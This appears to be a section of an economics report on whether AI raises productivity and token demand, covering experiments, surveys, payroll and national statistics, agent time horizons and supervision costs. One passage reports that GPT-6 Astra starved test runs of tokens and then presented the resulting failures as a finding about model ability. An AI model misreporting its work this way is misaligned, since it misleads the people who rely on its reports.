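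### Other workplaces

Most other experiments have found that AI speeds people up. The table gives results from *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Customer support at a large call centre | 15% more productive overall, 30% among novices and less-skilled staff, no gain among the most skilled |
| Programming with GitHub Copilot | 56% faster |
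| Programming at several firms | Gains of 10% to 30%, depending on the firm |
| Medical note-taking | Small gains in speed, with occasional errors that doctors have to catch |
| Entrepreneurs in Kenya | Less-skilled entrepreneurs had lower revenue and profit with AI than without it |

These results vary in reliability. The call centre introduced its assistant in stages rather than at random. The 56% figure comes from an experiment in which everyone wrote the same simple program, a task that Becker and colleagues consider unrepresentative of most software work.

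Less-skilled people gained most in the call centre but lost in Kenya, probably because the call centre had already chosen the task and the tool, while the entrepreneurs had to decide which advice to follow. According to SIEPR, weaker entrepreneurs tended to act on generic advice that didn't suit their business. This supports the view that human capability matters, although these entrepreneurs lacked business judgement more than knowledge of AI.

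The call centre also shows why a large productivity gain can create little demand for tokens. Suppose a support worker costs $4,000 a month, so that a 15% gain is worth $600. If the worker handles 800 chats a month and each uses 5,000 tokens, the tokens cost $2.24 at the $0.56 per million that Ramp's customers paid in October. The gain is worth more than 250 times the cost of the tokens, but buying twice as many wouldn't help the firm answer more customers.

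### What employers report

Executives report much smaller gains than the experiments suggest. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, taken between November 2025 and January 2026, 89% said AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. The average gain across all firms was 0.29%. The same executives expected AI to add 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25%.

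If an employee produces $10,000 of output a month, a gain of 0.29% is worth $29. That is not much more than the $16.32 a month that the median paying firm on Ramp spends, so low spending looks reasonable given what firms think they have gained. A gain of 2.25% would be worth $225 a month and could justify a much larger budget.

The 0.29% figure is rough because executives chose from five answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted a small gain as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained half a per cent might well have answered "no impact". If that were true of all 89% who gave that answer, the average gain would be about 0.74%. The executives are good at forecasting their own sales, but they can check those forecasts against their accounts, which don't show what the firm would have sold without AI.

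Another survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* by Baslandze and colleagues (2026), had more positive results. It found gains in labour productivity, with the largest in finance and high-skill services, and executives expected the gains to grow in 2026. The sample was 734 senior financial executives, mostly finance chiefs, according to a summary published by the Japanese research institute RIETI. The gains came mainly from earning more revenue with the same labour and equipment. Some of that revenue may have come from competitors, so the gain to the whole economy may be smaller than the firms' combined gains.

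Profits show a similar gap between individuals and firms. In McKinsey's latest survey, taken in May and June, 80% of those who use AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). But only 37% of all respondents said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit. The share was 39% in McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* (2025). The two-point difference is within the margin of error, so the share has probably stayed about the same.

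Neither percentage measures the size of the gain. The 80% is based on people's judgement of their own productivity, which METR's developers got badly wrong. A company counts equally towards the 37% whether AI added 0.1% or 20% to its profit, so the figure can stay flat while the total gain grows. Only about 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant.

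### What Danish payroll records show

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, such as accountancy, software development and teaching. They compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's launch for workers who used chatbots and similar workers who didn't.

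Two years after the launch, the two groups' pay and hours had changed by almost the same amount, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day and for those whose employers provided training and tools.

Workers used AI more when their employers supported it. Where employers gave no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% of workers had tried chatbots at work and 7% used them daily. Where employers gave all three, 93% had tried them, 28% used them daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. This would be expected if the way organisations work limits use, but the supportive employers may instead have had more work that AI could do.

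The study can't show whether the workers produced more, because its data on firms' finances end in 2022. Its pay records run until December 2024, before most firms had AI agents, and employees may produce more without getting a pay rise. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. In an earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated average time savings of 3%, or a little over an hour a week.

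### The latest national figures

American productivity is growing well, but economists attribute little of the growth to AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in businesses outside farming rose about 1.2% in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9% at an annual rate, the fastest growth since 2020. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

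National statistics are too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one executives report. The bureau's first estimate of productivity growth over the year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower than the revised one, a difference as large as the gain executives attributed to AI over three years.

In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics credited productivity growth to investment in equipment and research and to workers staying longer in their jobs. He didn't mention AI, though some of the equipment may be for it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues concluded in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that most of the pickup in productivity growth came before generative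 AI spread. They published the paper in November but had finished most of the analysis in June.

The clearest sign of an effect is in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there grew 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. The sector employs 1.8% of workers but, based on the blog's figures, produces about 7% of output, because its workers each produce about four times the average. An extra 6 points of growth there would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth.

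Some of this growth may come from selling AI instead of using it. A data centre that sells more computing with the same staff raises the sector's output per worker, even if its customers waste what they buy. Building data centres also adds to economic growth before anyone uses them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports Torsten Slok's estimate of the contribution from AI-related investment, which does not measure how productively customers use what was built.

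### The productivity J-curve

Weak productivity figures could also come before a large gain. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern as the productivity J-curve, and Humlum and Vestergaard think their Danish results are consistent with it. To benefit from a technology like AI, a firm has to redesign its processes and train its staff. This work creates something of lasting value, but official statistics mostly don't count a better process as output, though they would count a new machine. Measured productivity therefore falls while the firm builds the process and rises once it is in use.

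Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. In years 1 and 2, five of them stop their normal work to redesign how the firm operates. The half-finished redesign raises the other 95 workers' output by 4% in year 2, and the finished redesign raises all 100 workers' output by 8% in year 3. The last column counts the redesign work as output, valued at what the five would otherwise have produced.

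| Year | Workers redesigning processes | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 5 | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 5 | $98,800 | $103,800 |
| 3 | 0 | $108,000 | $108,000 |

Measured productivity falls 5% in the first year, although the firm produces as much value as before. In the third year it rises 9.3%, more than twice the true increase of 4%.

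In this example, the firm gives up $1 million of normal work and then gains $800,000 a year. If the new process had raised output by only 0.5%, the firm would have gained $50,000 a year and needed 20 years to recover the $1 million. The accounts for year 1 would look the same in both cases, so a dip in productivity is not evidence that a large gain will follow.

The hidden investment would conceal a 1% gain across the economy if workers spent only about 1% of their time on such changes, or 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. There is a precedent in personal computers, which firms invested in heavily in the 1980s. SIEPR notes that the gains didn't show up until the late 1990s, after firms had retrained staff and reorganised.

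### Whether the gains will stay small

Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues in *Russell's Teapot* (2026) that large gains will never arrive. Storm expects AI to replace some tasks but create others, because people have to supervise it and fix its mistakes. Poor code and security flaws can also cause damage long after the task is done, so the net gain would be small and soon fade.

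The time AI saves depends heavily on how often it makes errors. Suppose it saves 30 minutes on a task, but a serious error takes five hours to repair. If one task in ten has such an error, repairs use up the whole saving. At an error rate of 5%, the average saving is 15 minutes, and at 2% it is 24 minutes. Storm cites error rates of 3–8% for leading models on general factual questions and 30–50% on complex reasoning.

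Storm also cites Yotzov and colleagues' survey, but describes it as covering firms that actively use generative AI, when 31% of the firms surveyed used no AI of any kind. This mistake doesn't weaken the argument much, because even if every firm without AI reported no effect on productivity, about 84% of the firms with AI must have reported none either. Storm's figure of around 80% reporting no effect appears to come from an earlier version, in which Yotzov and colleagues wrote "over 80%".

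The main reply to Storm is that models have improved since the evidence was collected. Developers in the first METR trial were 19% slower with AI. Less than a year later, the ten who also took part in the second trial were 18% faster with it, although selection makes the size of the change uncertain. Carollo and colleagues cite research showing that better algorithms make models about three times more efficient each year and that new models complete longer software tasks. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

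Better models don't settle the dispute, because firms will give them harder work, on which errors may cost more to repair. Models improved up to the spring of 2026, but the share of McKinsey's respondents who saw an effect on profit did not rise. Storm was right in April that a price war was building, but cheaper tokens also make AI worth buying for a smaller productivity gain.

### Telling the explanations apart

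Some people think organisations' ability to use AI limits spending, and they cite the gap between individuals' productivity gains and those of firms. McKinsey found that the companies that profit most from AI fundamentally redesign their work around it, and it recommends that others do the same. But AI may suit those companies' work better, and McKinsey sells advice on such changes.

Those who think the supply of computing limits spending can argue that executives reported small gains because few firms had used agents by the start of 2026, and that demand will surge as the gains from agents spread. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had constrained their use of AI. This shows that price matters to them, but not that tokens were unavailable.

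Each explanation predicts something that researchers could measure.

| Why firms gain less than the trials suggest | What researchers would find if it were true |
|---|---|
| Firms lack the capability to use AI well | Help with redesigning work raises output at randomly chosen firms |
| AI suits few of their tasks | Work diaries show that AI speeds up only a small part of the week |
| AI's output is unreliable | The gain shrinks when researchers count repairs over the following months |
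| Statistics miss the gains | Customers get better or faster service while sales per employee stay flat |
| Firms have too few tokens | Teams with randomly higher limits produce enough extra to cover the cost |

The most useful experiment would test both firms' ability to use AI and their access to tokens. Researchers could randomly give some firms help redesigning their work, some a higher token limit, some both and some neither. Every firm would need to pay for its tokens so researchers could compare its extra output with its extra bill. The experiment would need to last several years, because productivity might fall before it rose in firms that get help redesigning their work.

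A single company could run the token-spending half of the experiment much sooner. Uber, for example, could raise its spending cap for randomly chosen teams and measure whether their extra output covered the extra spending.

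## Whether agents remove the need for human skill

A firm might not have to train its staff or redesign their work if agents could find tasks worth doing, do them and check the results with little direction. The number of tokens it used would then no longer depend on its employees' skill or hours. Its demand could grow until it ran into the price or the supply of computing, and people who think computing is the limit would be right about the future even if they are wrong about today. The argument has three premises:

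1. Agents are able enough to do valuable work from start to finish.
2. Firms let them run without someone directing each step.
3. The time people spend checking does not grow in step with what agents produce.

If the third premise is false, better agents only move the human limit from doing the work to checking it.

### How much agents can do

METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task it completes successfully half the time. Researchers find this by timing human experts on a range of tasks and estimating how likely the model is to complete a task of each length (foxphilip, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The 27 hours is how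 long the task would take a skilled person, and an agent may need far less. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, so at that pace it would pass a 40-hour working week in about two more months.

The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR had few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whichever method of calculation was used. However, a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure for the latest models could be anywhere from 12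 to 62 hours.

A bigger problem for the first premise is that the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. METR also gave models tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent needs this kind of judgement to find its own work in a business.

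Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two in its title, and none met the employee standard.

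A result that meets 65% of the standards can still save time, but someone has to find and fix what fails the other 35%. Hong and colleagues dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Agents will probably replace human effort one task at a time in most firms.

Agents are also improving quickly at freelance work but remain unreliable. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of real projects in fields such as architecture and video, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Newer models may do better, but a client who received 100 projects from Fable 5 would have had to check them all to find the 16 or so good ones.

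### Why half the time is not enough

Suppose a task would take an employee 27 hours, at $100 an hour, so that a correct result is worth $2,700. An agent attempts it for $100 of tokens and succeeds half the time, and a mistake that nobody notices costs the firm $2,700. If the firm uses every result unchecked, the gains and losses cancel out and it loses the $100 on average. If an employee spends three hours checking each result and discards the bad ones, the firm gains an average of $950 per attempt:

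0.5 × $2,700 − $300 − $100 = $950

Each good result takes two attempts on average, so the employee spends six hours checking for each one. The employee can therefore produce four and a half times as much as before, but the firm still needs an employee skilled enough to recognise a bad result.

The firm would need much less of the employee's time if software could do the checking. An agent that writes code can run the project's tests and try again until they pass, which is one reason agents have spread fastest in engineering. Trying again doesn't always help, though, because a model with an average success rate of 50% across many tasks may solve half of them every time and the other half never.

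Firms that can't check every result need a much higher success rate, which agents reach only on shorter tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models at 80% success. Naam's numbers imply that agents at OpenAI could do real tasks of only about 12 minutes at that success rate. The true gap could be smaller, because the benchmark estimates are extrapolations and some real requests may be impossible for anyone. Even if the gap were a fifth as large, benchmark horizons would greatly overstate what a firm can safely leave to an agent.

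### How much one person can supervise

Suppose an employee can review 20 agent results a day, at 24 minutes each, and each result takes 2 million tokens to produce. The firm's token use for that employee is then

tokens per day = (reviews per day ÷ share of results reviewed) × tokens per result

If the employee reviews everything, they can use at most 40 million tokens a day. At $0.56 per million, that costs $22.40 a day, or about $490 a month. More computing would not raise this spending, because the employee would not have time to review the extra results.

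Halving the error rate doesn't raise the cap either, as long as the employee reviews every result. If the rate falls from 20% to 10%, the firm gets 18 good results a day instead of 16, but it still uses 40 million tokens. The cap rises only when the firm trusts the agent enough to let some results through unchecked.

Suppose the firm can accept two undetected errors in every 100 results, and the employee catches every error in the results they review. If the error rate is e, the employee has to review at least a share 1 − 2%/e of the results.

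| Error rate | Share the employee must review | Results per day | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 22 | 44 million |
| 10% | 80% | 25 | 50 million |
| 5% | 60% | 33 | 67 million |
| 2.5% | 20% | 100 | 200 million |
| 2% or less | None | No limit | No limit |

Halving the error rate from 20% to 10% raises the cap on token use by only an eighth, but halving it from 5% to 2.5% triples the cap. At 2%, checking no longer limits token use. Agents could therefore improve steadily for a long time with little effect on spending, which would then rise suddenly as each kind of work reaches the error rate that firms will tolerate. That rate is probably much lower for payroll than for first drafts of advertisements. A reader of Kharazian's newsletter commented that AT&T gives an agent more autonomy only once its accuracy reaches the mid-to-high 90s. The reader cited no source, but such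 a rule would fit the example.

The cap also rises if agents take on longer tasks that are no harder to check. With 50 million tokens per result instead of 2 million, the same 20 reviews a day would allow spending of about $12,300 a month, more than the top 1% of firms on Ramp spend per employee. Reviewers usually have more to read after a longer task, but for some tasks automated tests or a quick look at the finished product may be enough.

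Firms could also pay for a second model to check the first. If the first model's error rate were 10% and the second caught 80% of the errors, the rate would fall to 2%, and the firm in the example could stop human checking. This would use more tokens and less staff time, as the argument requires. However, the two models may make the same mistakes. In Hong and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in an experiment too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer, and then reported the failures as a finding about the models' abilities. A checker that made the same mistake would have approved the report.

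### Whether agents work at weekends

Kharazian and Ryan Stevens, a colleague at Ramp, tested whether businesses let agents run on their own by looking at when they use tokens. Agents that ran day and night would use as many tokens on Sunday as on any other day, or about 14% of the week's total. Sunday's share of tokens instead fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. They concluded that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

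A low share on Sunday doesn't rule out a good deal of round-the-clock use. If a share a of tokens goes to agents that run evenly all week, and Sunday has a share s of all other use, then

Sunday's share = 14.3% × a + s × (1 − a)

The table solves this for a, using three guesses at s.

| Sunday's share of other use | Round-the-clock share, late 2025 | Round-the-clock share, third quarter of 2026 |
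|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 44% |
| 3% | 60% | 29% |
| 6% | 46% | 4% |

Card payments don't reliably show which row is right, because subscriptions renew on Sundays even when nobody is working. But the round-the-clock share falls in every row, which contradicts the idea that such agents are taking over business use, unless people have also sharply reduced their weekend use of AI.

Unattended work may still have grown rapidly, because a boom in coding during office hours could hide that growth. If the middle row is right and total token use rose fivefold, from 100 units a week to 500, round-the-clock use would have more than doubled, from 60 units to 146, while other use rose nearly ninefold, from 40 to 354.

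The weekly pattern is also better evidence of who starts agents than of who supervises them. If an engineer starts six agents on Tuesday morning and checks the results that evening, the agents have worked unattended all day, but on a weekday. Some automated services also follow their customers' hours. Another reader of Kharazian's newsletter pointed out that an agent could close every support ticket without human help and still use most of its tokens from Monday to Friday, because that is when the tickets arrive. The reader suggested recording who started each run and who acted on its output, which would be a much better test.

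Ramp may also miss the companies most likely to run agents on a large scale, because many very large firms buy tokens through cloud contracts that don't appear in Ramp's data. The study doesn't state how many firms it covers. At those firms, employees' working hours probably still largely determine when tokens are used, as one would expect if staff time limited spending.

### What OpenAI's records add

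OpenAI can see how long agents run and how many each person runs at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied how people used its agent Codex up to June 2026. OpenAI employed or paid all the researchers. Business customers already got 63.3% of their output tokens from Codex, although only 17.3% of their users had tried it in the previous four weeks. Agents can therefore account for most tokens even when people start them during the working day.

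These figures imply that a typical Codex user generated roughly ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average user did with ChatGPT. If everyone else at these companies used Codex as heavily, total token output would quadruple. The actual increase would probably be smaller, since the people with the most work for agents tend to adopt them first, but demand could still grow quickly without any new customers.

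People are also giving agents bigger jobs. In a sample of people with personal accounts, the share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated the times from the requests, so the figures measure what people asked for rather than what Codex finished.

OpenAI's staff know the models well, can use them without limit, and share advice on using them. Codex generated 99.8% of their tokens. Even so, on June 11 the median employee who used Codex had it running for only 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Neither a quota nor a lack of training can explain the median, so most employees must have run out of suitable work or of time to direct and check it. Johnston and colleagues excluded runs that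 scripts start automatically, so they missed some of the most autonomous use.

Comparing OpenAI with its business customers supports the view that organisations limit use. About two-thirds of Codex users at business customers never had two agents running at once during the week studied, compared with 10.7% at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the models' ability mattered, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. But OpenAI's employees use tokens at little cost, so price explains some of the difference. Few companies also have as much work that suits agents as OpenAI does.

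These barriers can fall quickly. In OpenAI departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens rose from close to zero in January to about 20% in early April, then to 75% within a month, while the company was running training sessions. The average legal worker at a business customer generated only 1.9% of their tokens with Codex. The speed of the change at OpenAI suggests that agents reduce the skill lawyers need to use AI heavily, but the company still had to persuade and train them.

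Checking the output remains a problem after people adopt agents. Johnston and colleagues cite research by Demirer and others that found that large gains in writing code only partly carry through to finished software, because the human steps that follow slow it down. They also cite work arguing that agents make expertise in a field more valuable, since the user has to recognise good and bad results. In legal work, for example, an agent may make knowing the law more important even if users no longer need to learn how to write a careful prompt.

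### Customer support

Customer support comes closest to meeting all three premises. The customer's question starts the work, so no employee has to think of a task or write a request. Customers also do some of the checking, because those who get a useless answer will usually ask for a person. Support teams' share of the spending Ramp can classify rose to 13.3% in October, though Kharazian noted that support had not grown as rapidly as engineering did early in the year.

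Demand for tokens in customer support has a different limit, the number of questions customers ask. Better agents would let a company answer more of these questions without staff, but, as in the call centre example, they wouldn't bring in more customers.

Kharazian's point that support suits cheap, fast models may apply more widely. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks. But in support, a better model pays for itself if it resolves only slightly more chats. Suppose a cheap model costs 50 cents per million tokens and an expensive one costs $20. A 5,000-token chat then costs a quarter of a cent on the cheap model and 10 cents on the expensive one. If each unresolved chat takes $5 of an employee's time, the expensive model pays for itself by resolving two more chats in every hundred.

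For simple questions about a delivery or a password, the expensive model probably wouldn't resolve even two more. It might for disputed insurance claims, where a wrong answer also costs more. A company can send simple questions to the cheap model and only difficult ones to the expensive model, so growth in customer support need not create much demand for tokens from frontier models.
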